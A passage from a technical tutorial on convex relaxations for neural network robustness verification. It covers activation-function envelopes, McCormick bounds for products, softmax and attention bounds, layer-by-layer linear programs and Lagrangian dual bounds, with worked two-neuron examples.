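The two expressions are equal at s = −u/(u − l). For any z in [l, u], the quantity s·z − (−σ)*(s) does not fall as s increases to this slope and does not rise beyond it, so one slope is best for every z. The biconjugate of −σ is the single line −u(z − l)/(u − l), and changing its sign gives the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The hull therefore consists of the points that satisfy three inequalities:

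- y ≥ 0;
- y ≥ z;
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Salman and colleagues credit these bounds to a 2017 paper by Ruediger Ehlers. The gap between the chord and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals

−lu/(u − l).

In the two-neuron network, the largest gap is 0.5 for the first neuron, on [−1, 1], and 0.375 for the second, on [−0.5, 1.5]. For an interval of fixed width w, the largest gap reaches its maximum of w/4 when zero is at the midpoint. It vanishes as zero approaches either end, so a neuron that is only just unstable loosens the relaxation only slightly.

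Halving both l and u halves the ReLU's largest gap, while the largest gap for a smooth function such as −x² falls to a quarter. The ReLU's gap shrinks more slowly because the kink at zero has the same shape at every scale. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022) mention this in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* as a reason to consider smoother activations in global optimisation.

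The same bounds, the function itself below and its chord above, work for every continuous convex activation, such as softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), or the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope to the left of zero. Wilhelm and colleagues list the scaled exponential linear unit (SELU) as convex, but it is not. It equals 1.0507z for positive z and 1.758(eᶻ − 1) for negative z, so its slope drops from 1.758 to 1.0507 at zero, whereas a convex function's slope never decreases. On [−1, 1], the chord has height −0.03 at z = 0, where SELU is 0, so the chord is not an upper bound. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, correctly classify SELU as S-shaped.

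### S-shaped activations

A function is S-shaped if it is convex up to some point and concave after it. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the hyperbolic tangent tanh both change from convex to concave at zero. If the interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, one envelope is the function itself and the other is the chord between the endpoints. The envelopes are harder to compute when l < 0 < u.

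To find the concave envelope, imagine a string stretched over the graph from left to right. It runs straight from (l, σ(l)) until it touches the curve at some point p ≥ 0, and then follows the curve to u. At p the chord is tangent to the curve, so its slope equals the derivative:

σ′(p)(p − l) = σ(p) − σ(l).

Carrasco and Muñoz call this shape "secant-then-function" and p the tie point. The convex envelope has the same shape turned around. It follows the curve from l to a point q ≤ 0 and then runs straight to (u, σ(u)), where

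σ′(q)(u − q) = σ(u) − σ(q).

No separate algorithm is needed for q, because −σ(−z) is also S-shaped and its concave envelope gives the convex envelope of σ after reflection.

The tangent equation has no closed-form solution for the sigmoid or tanh, but bisection solves it reliably. Let

F(p) = σ′(p)(p − l) − σ(p) + σ(l).

F is nonnegative at p = 0 because the convex part of the curve lies above its tangent there. F decreases for p > 0 because its derivative is σ″(p)(p − l) and σ″ is negative for these p. If F(u) is negative, F has exactly one root between 0 and u, and each bisection step halves the interval that contains it. If F(u) is zero or positive, no tangent point lies strictly inside the interval, and the concave envelope is the chord from l to u.

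For tanh on [−1, 2], the search for p starts with the interval [0, 2]. F is negative at the midpoints 1 and 0.5, and positive at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, so five steps place the root between 0.4375 and 0.5. Further steps give p ≈ 0.458, and the corresponding search for the lower tangent point gives q ≈ −0.770. To three decimals, the envelopes are:

- above: −0.762 + 0.816(z + 1) for z ≤ 0.458, then tanh z;
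- below: tanh z for z ≤ −0.770, then 0.964 − 0.582(2 − z).

At z = 0, where tanh is 0, the lower envelope is about −0.20 and the upper envelope is about 0.05. If we shorten the interval to [−1, 0.3], the upper tangent point 0.458 lies outside it, so the upper envelope becomes a single chord. The lower envelope still has two parts, with the tangent point q near −0.15.

Bisection leaves a small error in p, and the bound becomes unsound if a program uses the chord from l to a point q slightly beyond p, because that chord cuts below the curve. The tangent at q is sound. Since F(q) ≤ 0, this tangent is at or above σ(l) at z = l, and it is at or above the concave part of the curve because it is tangent there. It is therefore at or above the curve at both ends of the convex part, and so at or above the chord between those ends, which bounds the convex part from above. A program can thus use the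 tangent at the right end of the last bisection interval.

The conjugate is easier to compute than the envelope because its slope s is given, whereas the envelope requires finding the slope of a line that passes through an endpoint and is tangent to the curve. For tanh, Dvijotham and colleagues set the derivative of s·z − tanh z to zero, which gives z = ±arctanh(√(1 − s)) when 0 < s ≤ 1. The conjugate at s is the largest value of s·z − tanh z at l, u and whichever of these points lie in the interval. For the sigmoid, the corresponding points are where its output equals (1 ± √(1 − 4s))/2, so neither function requires iteration.

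*Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded* (Schweidtmann and Mitsos, 2018) used such envelopes in global optimisation. Wilhelm and colleagues later measured the extra computing time that the tangent points require. On [−3, 3], computing both bounds of the sigmoid and their slopes at a point took 0.90 microseconds with envelopes and 0.22 microseconds with bounds assembled from the parts of the formula. They consider this extra time minor compared with the rest of a global optimisation run.

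### Steps and maxima

Let σ be the step function that equals 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z > 0, with l < 0 < u. The lower envelope follows the lower level to the origin and then rises to the right end, and the upper envelope rises from the left end to (0, 1) and then stays level:

max(0, z/u) ≤ y ≤ min(1, 1 − z/l).

The hull is a quadrilateral with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, 1) and (0, 1), so four linear inequalities describe it. The gap at z = 0 is 1 however short the interval is, so narrowing the pre-activation bounds helps near the jump only if the new bounds exclude zero.

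The maximum of several variables, max(z₁, …, zₖ), is convex, so it is its own lower envelope. On a box with zᵢ in [lᵢ, uᵢ], its upper envelope depends only on its values at the corners. This is true of any convex function, because each point of the box is a weighted average of corners, and the function at that point is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. The upper envelope at a point is therefore the largest weighted average of corner values, over all weights that average the corners to that point. A linear program with one weight per corner can compute it. A window of four inputs has 16 corners, but each extra input doubles the number.

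For two inputs in [0, 1], max(z₁, z₂) is 0 at the corner (0, 0) and 1 at the other three, so its upper envelope is min(1, z₁ + z₂). A simpler bound starts from the largest lower limit and adds the amount by which each input exceeds its own lower limit. Here it gives z₁ + z₂, which is 2 at the corner (1, 1), where the maximum is 1. Salman and colleagues therefore point out that the max-pooling bounds from Ehlers's paper are not optimal.

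Dvijotham and colleagues compute the conjugate for max-pooling without listing corners. They treat each input in turn as the largest. For a given value m of that input, they set every other input separately to either its lower limit or its highest allowed value that does not exceed m, whichever makes s·z larger. They then maximise the resulting function of m by binary search.

### Products of two variables

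Products appear when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as transformers do. The function xy on a rectangle is neither convex nor concave, but its envelopes consist of flat pieces. Let x lie in [a, b] and y in [c, d]. The differences x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are all nonnegative, and multiplying them in pairs gives McCormick's inequalities for w = xy:

- from (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, w ≥ ay + cx − ac;
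- from (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0, w ≥ by + dx − bd;
- from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0, w ≤ by + cx − bc;
- from (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, w ≤ ay + dx − ad.

These inequalities are valid by construction, and the pointwise maximum of the two lower planes is also the convex envelope. The planes meet above the diagonal from (a, d) to (b, c), which cuts the rectangle into two triangles. The plane ay + cx − ac equals xy at (a, c), (a, d) and (b, c), the corners of the first triangle. Every point in that triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so a convex minorant of xy cannot exceed the same weighted average of the corner values, which is the height of the plane. The other plane equals xy at the corners of the other triangle, so the same argument applies there. For the upper envelope, the argument uses the other diagonal.

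At the centre of the rectangle, xy is (b − a)(d − c)/4 above its lower envelope and equally far below its upper envelope. Halving both intervals therefore divides both gaps by four.

The envelope of a dot product q₁k₁ + … + qₘkₘ equals the sum of the envelopes of its terms qᵢkᵢ if all the variables range independently over their own intervals. This sum becomes a loose bound when the q's and k's depend on the same network input, as happened with the two neurons of the running example.

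### GELU and Swish

GELU and Swish, two activations common in recent networks, have a dip to the left of zero. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Swish, also known as SiLU, is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Wilhelm and colleagues show that each is concave on the left, convex in the middle and concave on the right. The inflection points are at ±√2 for GELU and at about ±2.399 for Swish.

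If the interval contains only one inflection point, the function is S-shaped or a mirrored S there, and the tangent construction applies. On [1, 5], for example, the upper envelope of Swish is a chord from x = 1 to x ≈ 3.60 and equals Swish from there to x = 5.

If both inflection points lie in the interval, the lower envelope has three parts: a chord from the left endpoint to a tangent point, then the function itself, then a chord from a second tangent point to the right endpoint. Each tangent point solves the same equation as for S-shaped functions, applied at its end of the interval. It lies between the function's minimum and the inflection point on that side, so the search can start with that range. This is because the tangent at the minimum is horizontal and passes below both endpoints, while the tangent at each inflection point passes above the nearer endpoint.

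In this case, the upper envelope is the chord between the endpoints. On the left concave part, the function falls while the chord rises, so the function stays below the chord. On the right concave part, the function is steeper than the chord and meets it at the right endpoint, so it is below the chord there too. On the convex middle part, the function lies below the segment joining that part's ends, which are both below the chord.

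For Swish on [−3, 3], the upper envelope is 0.5z + 1.358. The lower envelope has tangent points near −2.15 and 2.15, and at z = 0 it equals the function, which is 0 there. If we treat Swish as a product of z and a sigmoid and apply McCormick's inequalities, the lower bound at z = 0 is −1.36, although Swish never falls below −0.28. The bound is loose because it lets the two factors vary independently. Wilhelm and colleagues call this the dependency problem and find the same loss of tightness in several other activations whose formulas use the variable more than once.

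Carrasco and Muñoz describe Swish as concave and then convex, which is true only on intervals that end before 2.399. On intervals that extend past this point, Swish is concave near the right end and lies above its convex envelope there. On [−3, 10], for example, the gap reaches 0.13. In their main result, they find envelopes for an activation composed with the affine map that precedes it, which are tighter than those of the activation alone.

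For activations without convenient tangent equations, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal et al., 2026) needs only a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steep the function can be. Between two sampled points, the graph cannot fall below the V formed by a line of slope −L through the left point and a line of slope L through the right point. The Piyavskii method takes each new sample at the bottom of the lowest V, raising the lower bound step by step.

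Kern and colleagues approximate the activation by straight segments, then use this method to shift each segment until it is provably below the function, or above it for the upper bound. The highest line of a given slope under the shifted segments is easy to find because only the segments' endpoints need to be checked. The result is slightly looser than the true envelope but still sound. For the activations that both support, their code takes 154 lines, compared with 1,340 in the established verifier α-CROWN.

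### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns K scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Classifiers often end with a softmax, which a verifier can ignore because softmax preserves the order of the scores. The correct class therefore has the largest weight exactly when it has the largest score, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, softmax also occurs in the middle of the network. An attention head computes a query vector for one token (a piece of the input) and a key vector and a value vector for every token it attends to. The scores are the dot products of the query with the keys, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores.

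*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu et al., 2023) derives convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on softmax from two ways of rewriting it. One writes the jth softmax output as aⱼ = 1/r, where r is the sum of exp(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all i. The lower bound replaces each exponential with the chord above it, which turns r into a larger affine function whose reciprocal is convex and at most aⱼ. The upper bound replaces 1/r with the chord above it, drawn between the smallest and largest possible values of r. This chord decreases in r, and r is convex in the scores, so the bound is concave.

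These bounds are not envelopes in general. With two scores, for instance, a₁ is the sigmoid of s₁ − s₂. Where this difference is always negative, the sigmoid is convex and is therefore its own envelope. The bound from the reciprocal is strictly lower between the ends, because it replaces the exponential with its chord, which lies above it there.

A verifier often doesn't need the whole envelope. If later layers give the softmax weights a₁, …, a_K the coefficients c₁, …, c_K, it needs only the minimum of c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K over the box of possible scores s₁, …, s_K. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes this minimum exactly. With yⱼ = exp(sⱼ), the objective is a ratio of two linear functions of y. This ratio is monotone in each coordinate, so the minimum occurs at a corner of the box. The best corner puts the scores with the smallest coefficients at their upper limits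 and the others at their lower limits. Only the number of scores at their upper limits is unknown, so sorting the coefficients leaves K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ.

For three scores in [−1, 1] with coefficients −1, 0 and 1, raising the first zero, one, two or three scores from −1 to 1 gives weighted sums of 0, −0.680, −0.405 and 0, so the minimum is −0.680. Bounding each weight separately gives a₁ ≤ 0.787 and a₃ ≥ 0.063, which yields a weaker bound of −0.724. No valid bound that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can exceed −0.680, because scores in the box attain it. The method finds −f*(0), the minimum of the envelope of the weighted softmax f, but not how the envelope varies with the scores.

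Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared this with CROWN, a verifier that passes linear bounds through the network, on small attention models for images of handwritten digits. For a model that distinguishes zeros from ones using 16 image patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images proved robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to 12.9%.

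The remaining looseness comes partly from the scores. The usual treatment bounds each product of a query entry and a key entry separately and adds the bounds (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that these products, not the softmax, make attention hard to verify. Finding the worst case for one head is NP-hard even with two tokens when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, but with a fixed query, a polynomial-time algorithm finds it exactly.

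The softmax is easier because each weight is the exponential of a single number, tⱼ = sⱼ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)). The exponential is its own lower envelope, and its upper envelope is a chord. If tⱼ lies in an interval of width w and the weight is at most A, the gap between the envelopes is at most Aw²/8. Ataei combines these envelopes with a relaxation that handles the products jointly. On every attention head of the language model GPT-2 small, the resulting bound is tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. This result is for single heads, with changes applied directly to each head's normalised input tokens.

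*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives up convexity and encloses the softmax weights with polynomials in shared variables, which preserves the dependence between two weights when one is subtracted from the other. The bounds of Wei and colleagues preceded it by three years, although the paper states that softmax had no earlier sound treatment for sets of inputs.

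### Envelopes by function

A hull is polyhedral if finitely many linear inequalities describe it, and a linear program can then represent it exactly. For functions of one variable, the table's entries apply when l < 0 < u. The sigmoid and tanh entries also require both tangent points to lie inside the interval, and the GELU and Swish entries also require both inflection points to lie inside it.

| Function | Lower envelope | Upper envelope | Polyhedral? |
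|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | u(z − l)/(u − l) | yes |
| Softplus, exponential | the function | chord between the endpoints | no |
| Step | max(0, z/u) | min(1, 1 − z/l) | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh | the function, then a chord | a chord, then the function | no |
| GELU, Swish | chord, function, chord | chord between the endpoints | no |
| max(z₁, …, zₖ) on a box | the function | largest average of corner values | yes |
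| xy on [a, b] × [c, d] | max(ay + cx − ac, by + dx − bd) | min(by + cx − bc, ay + dx − ad) | yes |
| Weighted softmax on a box | convex bounds; exact minimum known | concave bounds; exact maximum known | no |

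## From neuron envelopes to a lower bound for a whole network

To compute an activation function's envelopes, a verifier needs an interval containing the function's input, and that interval depends on all the earlier layers. The verifier therefore starts by bounding the first layer's pre-activations. It computes envelopes over those intervals, uses them to bound the second layer's pre-activations, and continues to the last hidden layer. One more minimisation then gives a lower bound on the margin.

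### The layer-by-layer convex program

In the exact problem, which minimises c·xₙ + d, only the activation constraints xₖ = σ(zₖ) are nonconvex. Suppose that pre-activation bounds lₖ and uₖ are known for every layer, and write σ̲ₖ and σ̄ₖ for the lower and upper envelopes of σ on those bounds. The relaxation minimises the same objective subject to

- x₀ ∈ C, where C is the input box;
- zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ for every layer k;
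- lₖ ≤ zₖ ≤ uₖ for every layer k;
- σ̲ₖ(zₖ) ≤ xₖ ≤ σ̄ₖ(zₖ) for every layer k.

The affine equalities are already convex, so they stay unchanged. The constraints in the last line are convex too, because the points with σ̲ₖ(zₖ) ≤ xₖ form the epigraph of a convex function and the points satisfying the upper inequality form the hypograph of a concave one. A standard solver can therefore find the global minimum.

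For a ReLU network on an input box, this is a linear program. Each unstable neuron contributes the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, and every other neuron contributes a linear equation. Sigmoid and tanh have curved envelopes, so they give a nonlinear convex program.

The linear program goes back to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), which used it inside a search. A satisfiability solver fixed some neurons as active or inactive, and the linear program ruled out combinations that no input could produce. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) dropped the search and treated a positive minimum as the proof. Wong and Kolter also trained networks to have a good bound, computing it from the dual problem instead of solving the linear program. Salman and colleagues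 extended the program to other activation functions and showed that many fast verifiers solve it approximately.

### Why the minimum is a valid bound

For any input in C, the values that the network computes satisfy the affine equalities by definition. If the pre-activation bounds are valid, each zₖ lies between lₖ and uₖ, and each pair (zₖ, xₖ) lies on the graph of σ, hence between the two envelopes. The computed values are therefore a feasible point of the program, and the objective value there is the true margin for that input. So the program's minimum is no greater than the true margin of any input in C, and if the minimum is positive, the property holds.

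We assumed valid pre-activation bounds, and we can compute them by the same reasoning. In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over the box. Suppose the bounds for layers 1 to k − 1 are valid. To bound a pre-activation in layer k, we minimize and maximize it subject to only the constraints from the earlier layers. Every real run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the minimum is a valid lower bound and the maximum a valid upper bound. By induction, the bounds are valid in every layer.

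### Two subproblems for every neuron

This recursion takes most of the computation. A network with N hidden neurons needs up to 2N subproblems before the final one, and those for later layers include all the constraints from earlier layers. The aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs need up to 600 linear programs (fewer in practice, since the first layer needs none). The bounds do not depend on the rival class, so all nine final minimisations for a ten-class classifier can use the same bounds.

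The subproblems for neurons in the same layer can be solved in parallel. Salman and colleagues spread theirs over a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. De Palma and colleagues wrote a solver that handles several hundred such problems at once on one graphics processor.

Most verifiers instead compute the intermediate bounds with a faster method and use the slower relaxation only for the margin, a compromise that De Palma and colleagues describe as typical. The method of Kern and colleagues keeps the recursion, computing one upper and one lower bound for each earlier neuron, but it passes single lines through the network and solves no linear program. Any such shortcut is sound as long as the bounds are valid, but it produces wider intervals and therefore larger triangles.

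### The two-neuron network

In the running example, with margin 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂, both neurons are in the first layer, so the pre-activation bounds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5] from interval arithmetic are exact. The triangle inequalities are

- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x and y₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1);
- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x + 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.75(x + 1).

For a fixed x, the objective is smallest when y₁ lies on its lower envelope and y₂ on its chord. The program therefore minimises the sum of the separate envelopes, whose minimum is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, at x = 0. This improves on the −0.9 from interval arithmetic because y₂ = 1.5 now requires x = 1, which forces y₁ to be 1. But the bound is still negative, so it does not prove the property. The program's minimiser is x = 0, y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.75. Running the network at x = 0 gives y₂ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, so the minimiser is not a counterexample either.

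A further step in Ehlers's procedure happens to settle this case. It adds the violation of the property as a constraint, here 0.6 + 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, and then minimises and maximises every variable again. Any violating input must satisfy all these constraints, which restrict x to [−0.2, 0.12] and so z₂ to [0.3, 0.62]. On that range the second neuron is always active, so y₂ = x + 0.5 exactly. The objective becomes 0.1 + 2y₁ − x, which is at least 0.1, so no input violates the property.

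The narrower ranges apply only to inputs that violate this property, so the verifier has to recompute them for every rival class. In a larger network, one pass may leave many neurons unstable. Ehlers suggests repeating the pass, since each set of tighter bounds gives a tighter linear program.

### Why the separate envelopes lose 0.25

The program's minimiser shows why its bound is 0.25 below the minimum of the whole margin's envelope. The value of an envelope at x is the lowest weighted average of the function's values at points that average to x. At x = 0, the program sets y₂ = 0.75, the average of the second neuron's outputs of 0 at x = −1 and 1.5 at x = 1. But it sets y₁ = 0, the first neuron's output at x = 0 alone.

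The envelope of the whole margin averages that margin over a single set of inputs with a single set of weights, so it doesn't allow this mixture. Averaging both neurons over −1 and 1 would give y₁ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.85, while keeping both at 0 would give a margin of 0.1.

Now compare the margin

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) on [−1, 1],

which equals 1 − |x|. The two ReLU terms have the envelopes −0.5(x + 1) and −0.5(1 − x), so the separate envelopes add up to 1 − 1 = 0 at every x. The envelope of the whole function is also 0, because 1 − |x| is concave and vanishes at both ends. Nothing is lost, although both neurons are unstable and both chords lie well above their ReLUs at x = 0. Each term is concave, so each reaches its envelope by averaging over the same two inputs, −1 and 1, with the same weights. In the running example, one term is convex and the other concave, and they need different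 averages.

For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the final program can be loose only if the output weights have both signs. If the weights are all nonnegative, the margin is convex and equals its own envelope. If they are all nonpositive, every chord runs between the two ends of the input interval, so the program again gives the margin's envelope.

With two inputs, even one unstable neuron can make the bound loose. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). On the unit square its maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives only the upper bound 1.5, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. So the margin 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂) has a true minimum of 0.25 but a computed lower bound of −0.25.

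The bad point is the corner (1, 1), where the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ is 0. The chord allows an output of 0.5 there, the average of the outputs at pre-activations −1 and 1. Those pre-activations occur only at the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose average is the centre of the square. The corner is not an average of other points in the square, but the neuron's constraint depends only on x₁ − x₂, which is 0 at both the corner and the centre, so it allows the same outputs at both.

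The bound also depends on how the network represents the function. Replacing 2·max(0, x) in the running example with 3·max(0, x) − max(0, x), computed by two neurons, leaves the margin unchanged, but the extra chord lowers the bound from −0.15 to −0.65. Sometimes a better encoding removes the loss. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation gives exact output ranges for every input interval. They also prove that max(x₁, x₂) has no such network.

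### Boxes, layers and early errors

According to Salman and colleagues, the program is loose because it relaxes each unstable neuron separately, builds the envelopes over boxes, and computes the pre-activation bounds recursively.

The box matters because the network may reach only a small part of it, as with the segment inside the square in the running example. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that if the reachable set is a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. They call the resulting looseness geometric loss, and distinguish it from functional loss, which comes from poor bounds on the activations over the set the verifier has chosen. They show that well-chosen linear bounds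 for ReLUs on a box have no functional loss.

When the domain is a box, convexifying the neurons of a ReLU layer together gives no tighter relaxation than convexifying them separately, because the convex hull of the layer is the Cartesian product of the neuron hulls.

Even a verifier that convexifies all the neurons of each layer jointly, over that layer's exact reachable set, can lose precision by treating the layers one at a time. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first hidden layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂. Its reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin arms along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over this set is 1. But the set's convex hull contains the point (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the arms, where the function is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove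 that point, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can give a bound above 0.

Errors in early bounds are different in kind, because they can make a stable neuron look unstable. To see this on its own, let v be the output g(x) of the running example and add a second hidden layer with two neurons:

p = max(0, v) and q = max(0, 1.2 − v), with the new margin 1.3 − p − q.

The true range of v is [0.1, 1.1], so both new neurons are always active, and the margin is 1.3 − v − (1.2 − v) = 0.1 for every input. A verifier given this range would obtain exactly 0.1. The program instead bounds v using the first layer's triangles, which give the minimum of −0.15 found above and a maximum of 1.1, which is exact. The neuron p therefore appears unstable. At v = −0.15, the program sets p = 0 and q = 1.35, and the new margin is −0.05.

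Interval arithmetic gives the much wider range [−0.9, 2.6] for v, and both new neurons appear unstable. Their chords are

p ≤ 2.6(v + 0.9)/3.5 and q ≤ 0.6(2.6 − v).

Even if the verifier then solves the final linear program exactly, using the triangle relaxation in both layers, the minimum is at v = 1.1, where the chords allow p = 1.486 and q = 0.9.

| Source of the bounds on v | Range of v | New neurons that appear unstable | Bound on the new margin |
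|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.1, 1.1] | none | 0.1 |
| Linear programs | [−0.15, 1.1] | p | −0.05 |
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.9, 2.6] | p and q | −1.09 |

Further layers can compound the error. Wong and Kolter compared bounds on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. When each input could change by up to 0.05, the first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, and the linear relaxation gave bounds close to that range. Passing ranges from layer to layer without envelopes gave [−11.68, 13.47], which is more than 600 times as wide as the true range.

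## Lower bounds from the dual problem

A solver for the layer-by-layer convex program gives a valid bound only when it reaches the program's minimum. If it stops early, it has a feasible point whose value may be far above the true minimum. In the two-neuron network, for example, the point x = 1, y₁ = 1, y₂ = 1.5 is feasible and has value 1.1, while the true minimum is 0.1. For curved activations, the solver also needs the envelopes and therefore their tangent points.

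Lagrangian duality avoids both difficulties. It removes the equations that link the layers from the constraints and adds their violations, weighted by multipliers, to the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives an easy problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the margin.

### Pricing the equations of the two-neuron network

Written in terms of the pre-activations, the margin of the running example is

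0.6 + 2·max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 0.5.

Only these two equations link the neurons to the input. Suppose we drop them and let x, z₁ and z₂ vary independently over [−1, 1], [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5], but add

μ₁(x − z₁) + μ₂(x + 0.5 − z₂)

to the objective. The numbers μ₁ and μ₂ are multipliers, and the extended objective is the Lagrangian. Each variable now has its own terms, so we can minimise over each one separately and add the results. With μ₁ = 0.75 and μ₂ = −0.75 the parts are:

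- The constants add up to 0.6 + 0.5μ₂ = 0.225.
- The input x has the coefficient μ₁ + μ₂ = 0, so it contributes 0.
- The first neuron contributes the minimum of 2·max(0, z₁) − 0.75z₁. This function equals 0.75, 0 and 1.25 at z₁ = −1, 0 and 1, so its minimum is 0.
- The second neuron contributes the minimum of −max(0, z₂) + 0.75z₂. This function equals −0.375, 0 and −0.375 at z₂ = −0.5, 0 and 1.5, so its minimum is −0.375.

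The total is 0.225 + 0 + 0 − 0.375 = −0.15, the same bound as the linear program gave.

Each neuron's contribution is minus a Fenchel conjugate, because the minimum of h(z) − μz is −h*(μ). Let h₁(z) = 2·max(0, z) and h₂(z) = −max(0, z), each on its own interval. The bound for arbitrary multipliers is then

q(μ₁, μ₂) = 0.6 + 0.5μ₂ − |μ₁ + μ₂| − h₁*(μ₁) − h₂*(μ₂),

where h₁*(μ) = max(−μ, 0, μ − 2) and h₂*(μ) = max(−0.5μ, 1.5μ + 1.5).

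The multipliers are slopes. The highest line of slope 0.75 below h₁ is 0.75z₁, and the highest line of slope −0.75 below h₂ is −0.75z₂ − 0.375. Replacing both terms of the margin by these lines and substituting z₁ = x and z₂ = x + 0.5 gives

0.6 + 0.75x − 0.75(x + 0.5) − 0.375 = −0.15

for every x. The two slopes cancel, so the lower bound is the same at every input.

### One conjugate per neuron

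In a network with n hidden layers, let the vector μₖ price the equation zₖ = Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and let xₖ stand for σ(zₖ). The Lagrangian is

c·xₙ + d + Σₖ μₖ·(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ − zₖ).

The output xₖ of a hidden layer occurs only in the next layer's equation, where its coefficient is λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁. (The transpose Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.) For the last hidden layer, the coefficient is λₙ = c. A neuron with the coefficient λ on its output and the multiplier μ on its input therefore contributes the minimum of λσ(z) − μz over [l, u], which is −(λσ)*(μ). Adding everything up gives the dual bound

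q(μ) = d + Σₖ μₖ·bₖ + min over x₀ in C of (W₁ᵀμ₁)·x₀ − Σ (λσ)*(μ),

where the last sum runs over all the hidden neurons. A problem with N neurons has become N minimisations over one number each, and one over the input set.

The minimization for each neuron is easy. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the neuron's contribution is the smallest of −μl, 0 and (λ − μ)u, which are the values of its objective at z = l, 0 and u. The conjugates of sigmoid and tanh can be computed without finding tangent points. Partly for this reason, Salman and colleagues recommend solving the dual when the envelopes are curved.

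For an input box with centre x̄ and radius ε, the input term is w·x̄ − ε‖w‖₁, where w = W₁ᵀμ₁ and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The input set need not be convex, as long as a program can minimise linear functions over it. Dvijotham and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can change at most k pixels. If each change is at most ε, the input term is w·x̄ minus ε times the sum of the k largest absolute values in w.

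### Any multipliers give a valid bound

For any input in C, the values that the network computes satisfy every equation, so the added terms are zero and the Lagrangian equals the margin at that input. If the pre-activation bounds are valid, the minimization that defines q(μ) includes these values, so q(μ) is at most the margin at every input in C, for any μ, which is known as weak duality.

A poor choice of multipliers therefore makes the bound loose but never invalid. In the running example:

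| μ₁ | μ₂ | Bound q(μ₁, μ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.15 |

With both multipliers at zero, violations cost nothing, and the bound is the one from interval arithmetic.

A program can search for better multipliers, stop at any time and keep the best bound found so far. Dvijotham and colleagues call such a method "anytime". For fixed values of the network variables, the Lagrangian is affine in μ, so q is a minimum of affine functions and hence concave. Any local maximum the search finds is therefore a global maximum.

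Apart from rounding error, the lower bound is valid as long as the pre-activation bounds are correct and the conjugates are not underestimated. For activations whose conjugates have no convenient formula, Dvijotham and colleagues divide [l, u] into short pieces. On each piece, they bound μz and −λσ(z) separately by the larger of their two endpoint values, which is correct when σ is monotone. They then add the two bounds on each piece. The largest of these sums is an upper bound on the conjugate, and shrinking the pieces makes it arbitrarily tight.

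The dual was tested on image classifiers with sigmoid and tanh activations, with a limit of 300 seconds for each image and rival class. For pixel changes of up to about 2 units on the 0–255 scale, the share of images that could not be proved robust nearly matched the share on which an attack succeeded. The semidefinite method used for comparison gave useful bounds only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

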